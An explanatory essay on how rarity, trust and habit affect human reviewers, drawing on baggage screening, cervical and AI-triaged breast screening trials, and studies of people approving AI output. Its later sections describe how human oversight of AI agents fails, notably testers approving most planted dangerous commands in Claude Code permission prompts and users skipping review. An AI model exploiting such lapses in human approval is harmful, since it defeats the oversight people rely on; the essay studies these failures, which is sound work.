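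False alarms affect how people respond to later alarms. Huegli (2021), in *Automation Reliability, Human–Machine System Performance, and Operator Compliance*, tested airport screeners with three explosives detection systems for cabin baggage. Whether screeners complied with an alarm depended on how likely the alarmed bag was to contain a target. Huegli recommends giving screeners clear instructions if fewer than half of the alarmed bags contain explosives, which is always the case at a real airport. In the example above, half of the alarms would be genuine only if the software raised a false alarm on about one harmless bag in 10 million.

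In practice, the share of targets among the X-ray images that screeners see depends much more on the fake threats that software projects into some images than on the filter. If 4% of the images contain a fake threat, a fivefold change in the number of real bombs makes no noticeable difference to that share. The fake threats also give screeners feedback, as *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains.

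The strongest case for alarm-only viewing is therefore that it saves work and that screeners may use the time to look more carefully. Its main risk is that a threat will be in a bag no screener sees. The National Academies point out that the explosives algorithms compare the materials in a bag with criteria developed for specified threats, and that no algorithm can find every threat without misidentifying some harmless items. If a terrorist uses a material that the criteria don't cover, the screener never gets the chance to notice that something looks odd.

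### Cervical screening with the virus test first

Cervical screening provides much better evidence, because a filter there changed prevalence for professionals in their daily work. Cytologists used to examine a cell sample from every woman screened. In the newer arrangement, a laboratory first tests the sample for human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes most cervical cancers, and a cytologist examines it only if the test is positive. The filter is a chemical test instead of an AI, but its effect on prevalence is calculated the same way.

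Testing women for HPV first can greatly increase the share of abnormal samples that cytologists see. *Real-world effectiveness of cytology and HPV-based screening strategy in cervical cancer screening* reports that in Chengdu, China, 2.8% of samples were abnormal when cytology came first, compared with 24.1% among women who had already tested positive for high-risk types of HPV other than the two most dangerous.

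*Cytology interpretation after a change to HPV testing in primary cervical screening* (Rebolj, Mathews and colleagues, 2022) compared HPV-first screening of 403,269 women with cytology-first screening of 931,539 women in six English laboratories. The same staff read both sets of samples. About 12% of the women in the HPV-first group tested positive for HPV, and 19% of these had high-grade precancerous changes or cancer. Among all women in that group, the figure was at least 2.3%, so the filter raised prevalence roughly eightfold, much as it did for the flagged pile in the worked example.

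| | Cytology first | HPV test first |
|---|---|---|
| Women referred at once for closer examination | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| High-grade disease found as a result, per 1,000 women screened | 14.5 | 16.4 |

Cytologists reported more abnormalities when they knew that the woman had tested positive for HPV, as the low-prevalence effect predicts. The increase was largest for borderline changes, where the adjusted odds of a report rose by 35%. With the HPV test first, cytologists caught 72% of the disease later found among women who tested positive. If both groups had the same amount of disease, cytologists caught about 63% with cytology first. A shift in criterion like the radiologists' would raise the catch rate from 63% to 71%, but the tasks are so different that the close match with the observed 72% may be luck.

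Among referred women with low-grade changes, the share with disease rose from 15% to 18%, and roughly half of the additional women referred had high-grade disease. A more lenient criterion alone would normally have lowered this share by bringing in weaker cases, so the cytologists may also have looked more thoroughly. *Multicentric study of cervical cancer screening with human papillomavirus testing* mentions the idea that cytologists become more meticulous when they know a woman is HPV-positive, but notes that studies have not consistently found an improvement.

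In women over 50, cytologists reported fewer high-grade changes when the HPV test came first, but they found just as much disease. The share of referrals for high-grade changes that proved correct rose from 71% to 83%. Rebolj and colleagues suggest that knowing the test result helped cytologists tell real disease from changes caused by ageing. At least part of the improvement has a simpler explanation. When cytology came first, doctors referred women with high-grade changes whether or not they had HPV. Testing for HPV first removed the women without the virus, including some whose ageing cells only looked diseased. The HPV test therefore removed some of the most misleading good items, which the baggage scanner left for its screeners.

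The study has limits. The women were not assigned to the two arrangements at random, although the analysis adjusted for age and deprivation. Four of the six laboratories tended to report more abnormalities with the HPV test first while the other two did so less, and Rebolj and colleagues found no satisfactory explanation for the difference. English cytologists work under close quality control, with two years of training, a rapid second review of samples and at most five hours of screening a day. Because the cytologists knew each woman's HPV result, the study can't separate the effect of seeing more disease from the effect of a label that marks a particular sample as suspicious. People who review cases flagged by an AI are usually exposed to both effects too.

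The label seems to influence reviewers in the other direction too. *Self-collection for primary HPV screening using dry swabs* reports that cytologists who know a woman's HPV status are more likely to call her cells normal if she tested negative and atypical if she tested positive. The shift toward "normal" is what one would expect from someone reading a cleared pile, and it would matter if a laboratory asked cytologists to double-check women whom the HPV test had cleared.

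### When vaccination makes disease rarer

HPV vaccination lowers the prevalence of precancer without any filter. In Ireland, *The effect of HPV vaccination on the rate of high-grade cytology* found that the share of high-grade results among 25-year-olds fell from 3.7% in 2015–2018 to 1.5% in 2019–2022, when vaccinated women began to reach screening age. *Cervical screening*, a European position paper, warns that rarer precancer will create additional challenges for the people who read the samples, because cytology is subjective.

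So far, the evidence mostly concerns the share of positive results that are correct. *Test Performance of Cervical Cytology Among Adults* (Teoh, Nam and colleagues, 2022) covers 46,988 US patients aged 21 to 35. Abnormal results were correct 17.4% of the time in vaccinated patients and 21.3% of the time in unvaccinated patients. For colposcopy, the closer examination that follows an abnormal result, *Are We Facing a New Colposcopic Practice in the HPV Vaccination Era?* cites a fall in this share from 79% to 67% among Scottish women aged 20 and 21 between 2008/9 and 2013/14.

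These declines would occur even if readers behaved as before. Suppose a cytologist catches 70% of disease and raises a false alarm for 2% of healthy women. At a prevalence of 2%, 42% of their positive results are correct, and at 1% only 26% are. If rarity also made the cytologist stricter, they would raise fewer false alarms and the share of correct results would fall less. Researchers therefore can't detect a low-prevalence effect from a drop in that share, which may even hide one. They would have to measure how many cases cytologists miss in vaccinated women, for example by having others re-read samples that the first reader called normal.

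Many countries now use the HPV test first, which makes disease more common again among the samples that cytologists read. But *Cervical screening* notes that a positive HPV test is a much weaker sign of disease in vaccinated women, so this increase will shrink as more of them reach screening age.

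## Evidence from AI-sorted breast screening

Breast screening is the best test of these predictions because researchers have tried each way of dividing the work on large numbers of women. In some studies, radiologists read lists with an unusually high proportion of cancers, or examinations that an AI had marked as normal. In others, they left the low-risk examinations unread, or read most of them once instead of twice.

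The AI tools separate examinations well enough that cancer prevalence differs greatly between risk levels. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* reports that, in the comparison group of women without earlier breast surgery or biopsy clips, radiologists found 0.6 cancers per 1,000 examinations at low AI risk, 10.4 at intermediate risk and 136 at elevated risk. Nearly two thirds of the examinations were low-risk, and a radiologist who read only those would find about one cancer per 1,700 examinations.

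### A list in which half the women had cancer

*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (2024) describes an extreme version of a flagged pile. Three radiologists read the mammograms of 758 women screened at Karolinska University Hospital in Sweden between 2010 and 2013. Half of the women were diagnosed with breast cancer within two years of that screening. Two radiologists read each examination, and if either flagged it, two of the three discussed whether to recall the woman. Nobody told the radiologists how common cancer was in the list. After a six-week break, they read the same mammograms again, this time with an AI's verdict and marks on the images.

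| | Original screening | Enriched list | Enriched list with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 61% | 81% | 75% |
| Specificity | 98% | 67% | 86% |
| Healthy women recalled, out of 379 | 6 | 124 | 53 |
| Criterion | 0.9 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| Discriminability (d′) | 2.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |

Specificity is the share of healthy women whom the radiologists correctly pass, so it is 100% minus the false-alarm rate. (The paper's abstract gives the original figure as 98%, or 323 of 379, which would be 85%. The count in its results section is 373, which does come to 98%.)

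The radiologists who read the enriched list caught many more cancers than the original readers and recalled about 20 times as many healthy women. The paper attributes this to the radiologists gradually noticing how much cancer there was and becoming more willing to recall women. The result agrees with Evans and colleagues' comparison of clinic and laboratory and shares its weakness, because only the original decisions affected patients. Different radiologists also made those original decisions, about a decade earlier.

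A more lenient criterion doesn't fully explain the results in the table. If the original readers had just lowered their criterion to −0.2, they would have caught about 92% of the cancers and recalled about 16% of the healthy women. The study radiologists caught fewer cancers and recalled more healthy women than that, probably in part because they had no access to earlier mammograms, biopsy history or reported symptoms.

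With the AI, the radiologists' criterion moved more than a third of the way back to the original. The researchers had set the AI's cut-off to match the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening, so it was much stricter than the criterion these readers had come to use. In their individual readings, the radiologists changed 168 assessments from suspicious to normal after seeing the AI's result and only 6 from normal to suspicious. As a result, they missed 39 cancers that they had found without the AI and found 16 that they had missed without it.

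In a real flagged pile, typically one or two examinations in a hundred show cancer, not one in two, so any shift towards leniency should be much smaller. These examinations also come with AI scores, which may counteract the shift.

### Examinations tagged as normal

If richer lists make radiologists more lenient, lists with almost no cancer should make them stricter. The best evidence comes from PRAIM, a German study of 461,818 women and 119 radiologists reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. The AI tagged 56.7% of the examinations as normal. Two radiologists still read every examination, but each could choose, case by case, whether to use viewing software that displayed the tag. An examination was placed in the AI group if at least one radiologist used this software and in the control group if neither did.

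The software had a tab that showed only normal-tagged examinations in sequence for faster reading, so radiologists who used it were reading examinations that were almost all cancer-free. The median reading time was 16 seconds for examinations tagged as normal and 30 seconds for those without a tag. The researchers couldn't measure reading times in the control group, so it is unknown how much of the difference is due to the tag. Images with nothing suspicious probably take less time to read even without a tag.

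The AI also analysed the control group's examinations, although the radiologists submitted their reports without its support. We can therefore compare what happened across the two groups to examinations that the AI classified as normal.

| Examinations tagged as normal | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 154,891 | 107,164 |
| Sent to a consensus conference | 5.2% | 5.1% |
| Women recalled | 1.23% | 1.08% |
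| Women with a biopsy, per 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Cancers found | 20 | 25 |
| Cancers found, per 1,000 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Radiologists in the AI group found cancer little more than half as often as those in the comparison group. This is what one would expect if the rarity of cancer, or the AI's "normal" label, made them less likely to catch cancers the AI had missed.

The rest of the table fits that explanation less well. Radiologists who became stricter or searched less thoroughly should also have recalled fewer women, but the AI group's recall rate was slightly higher. Of the women recalled, 4% in the AI group had a biopsy, compared with 7% in the control group, so the additional recalls seem to have had weak reasons. Perhaps the radiologists who liked the AI software were also quicker to recall women, which could hide a shift toward fewer recalls.

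Self-selection makes these counts hard to interpret. Radiologists could see the tag in the worklist before choosing which software to use, and some read all the normal-tagged examinations with the AI software, then switched to their usual program for the others. If they also switched when a normal-tagged examination looked odd, they would have moved cancers from the AI group to the control group. The study's main analysis adjusts for the radiologist and the AI's classification, but these counts are unadjusted.

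The numbers are also small. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large roughly one time in twenty. For 59% of the women in the AI group, only one of the two radiologists used the AI software. The other radiologist saw no tag and could have caught a cancer that the first one missed, which would make any effect of the tag look smaller than it was.

Even a perfect comparison of cancers found would not give a catch rate, because the counts leave out cancers that the AI and both radiologists missed. Those are found only when a woman develops symptoms or attends her next screening. PRAIM's researchers planned to follow the women for two to three years, but their published results cover only cancers found through the screening itself.

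### The value of reading the cleared pile

PRAIM's data also help show how much the programme gains from having radiologists read the examinations the AI tagged as normal. At the control group's detection rate, radiologists in the AI group would have found 36 cancers among these examinations instead of 20. Even if the AI caused the whole difference, that is 16 fewer cancers found among 260,739 women.

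The same software had a second function, a "safety net" for examinations that the AI considered highly suspicious. Radiologists first read the examination without help. If they called it normal, an alert marked the suspicious area and prompted them to reconsider. The alert appeared in 2,233 examinations, and radiologists changed their minds in 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. The paper counts all 204 as cancers that would otherwise have gone undetected. That count may be too high, because the second reader might have found some of them, but it is still many times larger than 16.

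The safety net flags a few examinations where cancer is common. At least 9% of the women whose examinations it flagged had cancer. Radiologists rejected more than half of the alerts, and nobody will know how many of those women also had cancer until the follow-up is complete.

The researchers then calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the normal-tagged examinations. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, compared with 17.6% when radiologists read everything. Recalls would have been 15.0% lower than in the control group, and the number of readings would have fallen by 56.7%.

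Radiologists in the AI group did about 310,000 readings of normal-tagged examinations and recalled 1,905 women to find 20 cancers, or 95 recalls for each cancer. Among the other examinations, they recalled about 6 women for each cancer. At the rates in the table, someone who reads 5,000 examinations a year would see a detectable cancer among the normal-tagged ones only once every one and a half to three years. That is probably too rare for a reader to stay alert or to learn from experience what the AI tends to miss.

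One assumption in the calculation deserves suspicion. It takes the radiologists' decisions on the remaining examinations as they were, but if the cleared pile disappeared, cancer would be more than twice as common in the work that was left. Judging by the Karolinska study, radiologists might then recall more women. (Vara, the company that makes the AI, funded PRAIM and took part in its design and in writing the report.)

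### Leaving the cleared pile unread

The AITIC trial, run in Córdoba by Elías-Cabot and colleagues, tested this arrangement with real radiologists. The AI scored each examination from 1 to 10, and in the AI arrangement radiologists did not read those scored 1 to 7. Every examination also went through ordinary double reading, so each woman served as her own control.

According to OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis*, the AI arrangement needed 22,768 readings instead of 62,602 and found 228 cancers instead of 198, or 7.3 per 1,000 women compared with 6.3.

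The recall rate rose from 4.8% to 5.5%, a relative increase of about 15%. The trial's plan allowed at most 5%, so the AI arrangement failed this test, contrary to Allegretto's report that it passed. PRAIM's calculation had predicted a 15% fall.

Recalls must have risen even more among the examinations that radiologists read, because ordinary readers recalled some women whom the AI rated low-risk, and no such women were recalled under the AI arrangement. In PRAIM's control group, 15% of recalls came from normal-tagged examinations. If the share was similar in Spain, recalls from flagged examinations rose by about a third.

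Higher prevalence may have contributed to the rise in recalls. At least 2.1% of the women the AI flagged had cancer, compared with 0.8% of all women, which is close to the largest increase possible when 36% of examinations are flagged. But the radiologists also saw the AI's assessment, which alone could have led them to recall more women. Recalls rose by 1.3 percentage points with ordinary digital mammography but hardly changed with tomosynthesis, which shows the breast in thin layers. The AI removed about the same share of examinations in both, so if prevalence were the main cause, recalls should have risen in both.

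Radiologists in AITIC also read every examination as usual, so the study offers a rare look at the examinations that AI sorting would leave unread. Ordinary and AI-sorted reading together found 252 cancers.

| | Unread pile | Flagged pile |
|---|---|---|
| Examinations | 19,917 | 11,384 |
| Known cancers | 11 | 241 |
| Found by ordinary double reading | 11 | 187 |
| Found by the AI arrangement | 0 | 228 |

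The AI arrangement missed 11 cancers that were in the pile no radiologist read. Most of them were subtle, and 9 were in tomosynthesis examinations. The radiologists in the AI arrangement also missed 13 cancers in the pile they did read that the ordinary readers found, but they found 54 that the ordinary readers missed.

The 11 is a minimum, since it includes only cancers that ordinary reading could find. Radiologists might find fewer than 11 if they were asked to check a pile labelled "low risk", because the ordinary readers saw these examinations unlabelled and mixed in with all the others. If a label reduced detection by as much as the raw PRAIM figures suggest, radiologists would find about 6 of the 11.

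AITIC can't show how many cancers both arrangements missed. It also can't compare how many cancers each would have left to appear later, because doctors treat any cancer that either arrangement finds.

### Reading most examinations once

MASAI, a Swedish trial, is the only one of these studies that randomly assigned women to AI or ordinary reading. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. The same AI as in AITIC scored each examination from 1 to 10, with each score meant to cover about a tenth of examinations. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. In the control group, two radiologists read every examination without AI. A human therefore looked at every woman's images, but *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* puts the share read by only one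 radiologist in the AI group at around 90%.

Radiologists could see the AI's score in the worklist and next to the images, so they knew when a case was low-risk. The software hid its marks on suspicious areas until the radiologist had finished a first reading. It also flagged the 1% of examinations with the highest risk, and the radiologists had instructions to recall those women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. Before each session, they rolled a die to decide which of the two groups they would read.

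Radiologists did 44% fewer readings in the AI group but found 338 cancers among 53,043 women, compared with 262 among 52,872 in the control group. The more important result is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next screening. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) reports 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group after two years of follow-up.

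| | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Catch rate | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The 12% drop in interval cancers, which received much of the attention, could easily be due to chance, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* calls it nonsignificant. The counts are compatible with anything from about 35% fewer interval cancers to about 19% more. The trial did establish that the AI arrangement was no more than 20% worse, the limit its designers had been prepared to accept.

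Allegretto reports in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that the increase in the catch rate was statistically significant. But while radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening in the AI group, only 11 fewer appeared in the next two years. Because the women were assigned at random, both groups should have had about the same number of cancers, yet the totals were 420 in the AI group and 355 in the control group. Many of the additional cancers therefore probably would not have come to light within two years without AI. Some would have turned up at the next screening, when the delay could have mattered, and others might never have caused harm. Without the 65 extra cancers, the AI group's catch rate is 77%, which is still no worse than the control group's.

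This is reassuring about the low-prevalence effect in the arrangement as a whole. If seeing a low score had made radiologists very careless, with no second reader to correct them, there should have been more interval cancers, unless the AI's help elsewhere made up for it. MASAI can't rule out that it did.

### Gains that can hide a loss

Together, the trials give fairly strong evidence that programmes can use AI to cut radiologists' work by about half without finding fewer cancers. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, found that screening with AI-sorted examinations detected about as many cancers as before (2% more, with a margin of error from 2% fewer to 7% more) and led to 11% fewer recalls. Each study had set the AI's cut-off to preserve the programme's earlier catch rate, which helps to explain why their detection results are so similar. The effect on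 recalls varied a great deal, and recalls rose in AITIC, so a programme can't count on a reduction.

There is less evidence that AI *raises* detection. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that only one randomised trial has shown an increase, in one country and with one AI system. After Denmark's programme introduced AI, it reported a rise from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers detected per 1,000 women and fewer false alarms, but other things may have changed at the same time.

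None of these totals shows how well radiologists do on the cancers that the AI misses, because there are so few of them. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* ran the version of the AI used in MASAI on Norwegian mammograms. The AI gave 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening a score of 10. If that share also held for the 262 cancers in MASAI's control group, about 34 of them would have scores below 10. If seeing the AI's score, or reading alone, made radiologists in the AI group miss half of such cancers, they would miss 17. The trial could still report 76 more cancers than in the control group if the AI helped them find 93 others.

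Programme managers could reasonably accept that exchange, but the human check on the AI's mistakes would then be half as effective, and nobody would know this from the published results.

### How many of the AI's misses radiologists catch

The Norwegian data also allow a rough estimate of how hard these cancers are to find for radiologists who have not seen an AI score. In those data, 45.0% of interval cancers had a score of 10, a much smaller share than among cancers found at screening. The estimate below applies both shares to MASAI's control group.

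| Cancers in the control group | AI score of 10 | AI score below 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Found at screening | 228 | 34 |
| Interval cancers | 42 | 51 |
| Radiologists' catch rate | 84% | 40% |

On this estimate, two radiologists working without AI catch most of the cancers that the AI scores as high-risk but fewer than half of the others. The exact percentages are unreliable because the Norwegian and Swedish programmes may differ, but the gap is so wide that better data would probably still show it. The gap exists because the AI and the radiologists tend to miss the same cancers. Rarity and labels can't explain it, since these radiologists read an ordinary mix of examinations with no scores.

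Some of those cancers were not visible on the screening images. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the screening images for 46 interval cancers, knowing the diagnosis. An AI had given 19 of these cancers a low score. In 12 of the 19, the reviewers still judged that the original "normal" result had been correct. The other 7 had at least some visible sign, but even those would have been harder to find for someone who didn't know there was a cancer to look for.

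To measure how the AI affects radiologists reading the mammograms it has cleared, researchers would therefore have to compare how often radiologists detect the same kind of AI-missed cancer when they can see the AI's verdict and when they can't.

In the laboratory study *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, the second reader made the final decision after either an AI or another radiologist had read the examination. The second reader raised the share of cancers caught much less when the AI read first (from 83.6% to 85.2%) than when a radiologist did (from 84.3% to 90.7%). Second readers may have trusted the AI too much, or the cancers it missed may have been harder to detect. The AI also raised more false alarms than the radiologists did, which may have made its correct warnings easier to dismiss. Cancer was much more common than in real screening,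 so rarity can't explain the difference.

A wrong AI verdict can strongly influence radiologists in experiments. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports one in which their median catch rate fell from 71% to 39% when the AI failed to mark the cancer. Nobody has yet shown a fall of that size in a working programme.

The MASAI researchers are best placed to look for a low-prevalence effect. Kristina Lång, who leads the trial, told Allegretto in January 2026 that they were also running the AI on the control group's examinations. They can then compare radiologists' performance on low-risk examinations in the AI group, where radiologists saw the score, with their performance in the control group, where they did not. Lång expected to test whether the AI reduces false alarms in low-risk examinations and misses in high-risk ones. She didn't mention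 the miss rate in *low-risk* examinations, which is the most important number for the low-prevalence effect.

Random assignment would remove the self-selection that makes PRAIM hard to interpret, and the interval cancers would supply the missing part of the denominator. But one radiologist read each low-risk examination in the AI group and two read each in the control group, so the fairest comparison would be with the control group's first reader alone. There may also be too few cancers to detect a modest fall in the catch rate. If the Norwegian shares are right, each group had about 85 cancers with scores below 10, and fewer with scores of 1 to 7, which count as low-risk. With 85 in each group, a fall from 40% to 20% would probably be detectable, but a fall to 30% would probably not.

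## Confirming AI output that is mostly correct

The breast-screening studies couldn't establish whether radiologists miss cancers in cleared examinations because cancer is rare there or because an AI has labelled the images normal. The same problem arises in confirmation review, where a person approves an AI's drafts, decisions or commands one after another. Someone who approves a wrong one may have stopped expecting errors, trusted the AI over their own doubts, or clicked "approve" out of habit.

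### Rarity, trust and habit

These explanations are hard to separate because they all follow from the AI's high accuracy. If an AI is right 98 times out of 100, errors are rare, the reviewer has some reason to trust it, and the reviewer has 49 items to approve for every one to reject.

People can trust a machine too much in two ways. Automation complacency is checking a machine less because it has been reliable. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, describes automation bias as the tendency to accept automated recommendations while disregarding contradictory information. A complacent lawyer doesn't look up the citation in an AI-drafted brief, while a lawyer with automation bias looks it up, can't find it and assumes the database is incomplete.

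An experiment could separate the effect of rare errors from the effect of trust in the AI by varying the error rate and the presence of an AI verdict independently. Suppose four groups of clerks check benefit decisions. Half of the decisions are wrong for two of the groups, and only 2% are wrong for the other two. At each error rate, one group also sees the message "AI check: correct" beside every decision. Comparing the share of errors each group catches could show how much each effect contributes to missed errors.

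| | 50% wrong, no verdict | 50% wrong, AI verdict | 2% wrong, no verdict | 2% wrong, AI verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only rarity matters | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Only trust matters | 80% | 75% | 80% | 50% |

The bottom row shows what to expect if people soon stop trusting a verdict that is wrong half the time. In that case, the verdict does the most harm when it is usually right. An experiment with only the last group would produce a catch rate of 50% under either explanation.

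To test for habit, the experimenters could give the clerks frequent trivial reasons to refuse, such as a missing date, while keeping the serious errors at 2%. If the clerks then caught more of the serious errors, habit would be the most likely cause of the earlier misses, because those errors would be just as rare as before and the AI just as reliable about them.

The main studies of people checking AI output have not used this full design, though a few come close to isolating the effect of the verdict.

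### Monitoring reliable automation

Research on complacency grew out of concern about automated cockpits. In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh compared operators whose automation had constant reliability with operators whose automation varied in reliability. After about 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group was substantially worse at detecting the automation's failures. But when monitoring was their only task, operators detected failures very efficiently in both conditions.

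This suggests that operators who had other work shifted their attention to that work once the automation seemed dependable. People who approve an AI agent's commands usually have other work too, so they more closely resemble the operators who did badly.

In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), Molloy and Parasuraman had the automation fail only once. In two of the three kinds of task, participants were more likely to notice the failure if it came early in a half-hour session than near the end. In the third, they noticed it equally well in both periods. The design is realistic, but it yields only one hit or miss per person, so a precise estimate requires a great many people.

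### One dangerous command among routine prompts

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, recently ran a large test of this kind. In manual approval mode, Claude Code asks the user for permission before actions such as running a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports how 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, handled these prompts in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered.

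Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. They refused about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

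The striking decline accounts for little of the problem. Testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session, before their attention had much time to fade or they had much time to form a habit of approving. Testers who already used such tools may have started with that habit, though.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. This rate alone doesn't show carelessness, because a perfect reviewer would approve even more if nearly all the commands were harmless. The 39% rate at which users reject Claude's plans is more informative. If they approved prompts out of blanket trust in Claude, they should approve its plans just as readily.

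The contrast doesn't show whether rarity or habit is the cause. A user may reject a plan because they would prefer a different approach, so plans give users far more to object to than routine commands do. A plan in plain language is also easier to judge than a line of shell code.

Many Claude Code users have stopped reviewing some or all commands. Anthropic reports that 62% have either used a mode that skips permission prompts or told the tool not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in the prompt-skipping mode.

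### Why the testers approved it

Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most human approvals with an automated check, so a low human catch rate helped its case. The test had more than a thousand participants and is still worth taking seriously, but a group without a commercial interest in the result should repeat it.

The testers also had little to lose, because they were not working on their own code. A dangerous command does almost no harm in a test environment, so even an ideal reviewer would need stronger evidence of danger before refusing one there. Developers whose own files are at risk have more reason to read the prompt. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful than usual.

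There is some evidence that people let harmful actions through in their own work. Anthropic used a model to grade real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database. Because the sample includes only flagged sessions, it can't be used to estimate how common such actions are or what share of them users catch.

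Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the testers, so we can't calculate their discriminability (d′) or their criterion. For illustration, if they refused 3% of harmless prompts, which is how often users refuse prompts in general, their d′ would be about 0.8 and their criterion about 1.5, which would mean they were very reluctant to refuse. After 50 prompts, a catch rate of 5% would be hardly better than refusing 3% of prompts at random. If they refused fewer harmless prompts, they were better at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones and even more reluctant to refuse.

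The fall from 17% to 5% has several possible causes. By the 50th prompt, a tester has spent more time on the task, seen more evidence that dangerous commands are rare, gained more reason to trust Claude and clicked "approve" many more times. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when to show the dangerous command. If testers who clicked through quickly were more likely to get past 50 prompts, the late group would contain more careless people, and the fall for any one tester would be smaller than the fall between the groups.

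The study also can't isolate the effect of rarity, because no group saw dangerous commands often. Anthropic could have tested this by giving some testers a dangerous command in every fifth prompt. To test the effect of trust, it could have told others that the same commands came from an unknown programmer. The study shows that people in this position approve most dangerous commands, but it doesn't show why.

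### Experts checking AI ratings

In most other studies, errors are so common that rarity can't be the main explanation. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) asked 12 experts with teaching experience to check an AI's ratings of 12 teaching videos. The experts first scored each video themselves from 1 to 5 on ten aspects, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated how much they agreed with each one, and could revise their own scores.

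The researchers altered 34 of the 120 AI scores by at least two points. They kept 26 in the analysis and left out 8 that did not meet their conditions, for example because the experts had no clear consensus. They warned the experts that the AI could be wrong, but did not tell them that errors had been planted.

The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and with 10% of the sound scores. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and only 55% of the four-point errors, in which the AI gave the best possible score instead of the worst, or the reverse.

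These rates correspond to a d′ of about 1.1 and a criterion of about 0.7. A reviewer with the same d′ who wanted to make as few mistakes as possible would have used a slightly higher criterion. So we don't need excessive trust or habit to explain why the experts missed more than half of the errors. They may have found good and bad ratings hard to tell apart. Teaching quality is partly a matter of opinion, and the experts agreed only moderately with each other before they saw the AI's scores.

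Dong and colleagues also report that noticing a bad AI score rarely led experts to revise their own. The experts changed their score in 21% of cases with a planted error and 17% of cases with a sound AI score. They had already scored the videos without the AI, so those who spotted a bad AI score usually had no reason to change their own.

In most confirmation review, by contrast, the AI's output takes effect unless the reviewer objects. For example, if a doctor feels uneasy about a drafted reply but does nothing, the reply still goes out. *EduPanel* doesn't show how often people would notice an error and still let it through under those conditions.

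Sometimes reviewers miss an error because they don't know enough to recognise it. One of the videos placed DNA replication in the wrong phase of cell division. All 12 experts accepted this when they watched it without the AI, and one commented that they lacked the knowledge to judge. (The AI flagged the mistake.)

### Code that passes its checks

Lack of knowledge also mattered in an experiment where 36 people each completed six Python tasks with a coding agent (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026, *Looks Fine to Me*). The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automated checks in two, and in the other two had a silent defect that the checks didn't catch. The code had to pass the checks before participants could hand it in, but the instructions explained that the checks covered only basic functions.

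Participants fixed 28 of 71 silent defects, or 39%. For 34 of the 43 they did not fix, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than the required check before accepting the code, but often nothing they did could have exposed the defect. In one task, for example, the agent's code was supposed to add up a customer's charges and subtract refunds, but it ignored the refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but testing a charge together with an equal refund would.

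| Outcome for the 43 unfixed defects | Cases |
|---|---|
| No evidence of the defect came to light | 34 |
| The participant had the evidence but misread it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

The pattern resembles Peltier and Becker's eye-tracking results, where searchers had never looked at most of the targets they missed.

Rarity is an unlikely explanation, because two thirds of the tasks contained a defect. Trust in the passing checks is more likely, since a pass is an automated signal that the code is fine, and one participant reported assuming that it was. But every group had the checks, so their effect can't be isolated. Programming skill also seemed to matter, as the six beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects and the seven advanced programmers fixed 57%.

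Participants improved after seeing how their first three solutions had done. They fixed 28% of the silent defects in the first round and 51% in the second. They were no more likely to do extra checks in the second round, but their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better.

A visible failure may also have made people more careful, though only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. This last group had only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up, it suggests that people's care depended more on their trust in the AI than on how rare errors seemed, because one correct result is little reason to conclude that errors have become rare.

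### Radiologists who see a wrong verdict

Medical studies give stronger evidence that an AI's verdict can mislead people even when its errors are common. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assign mammograms to categories of suspicion. The radiologists believed the suggested categories came from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which gave the system credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

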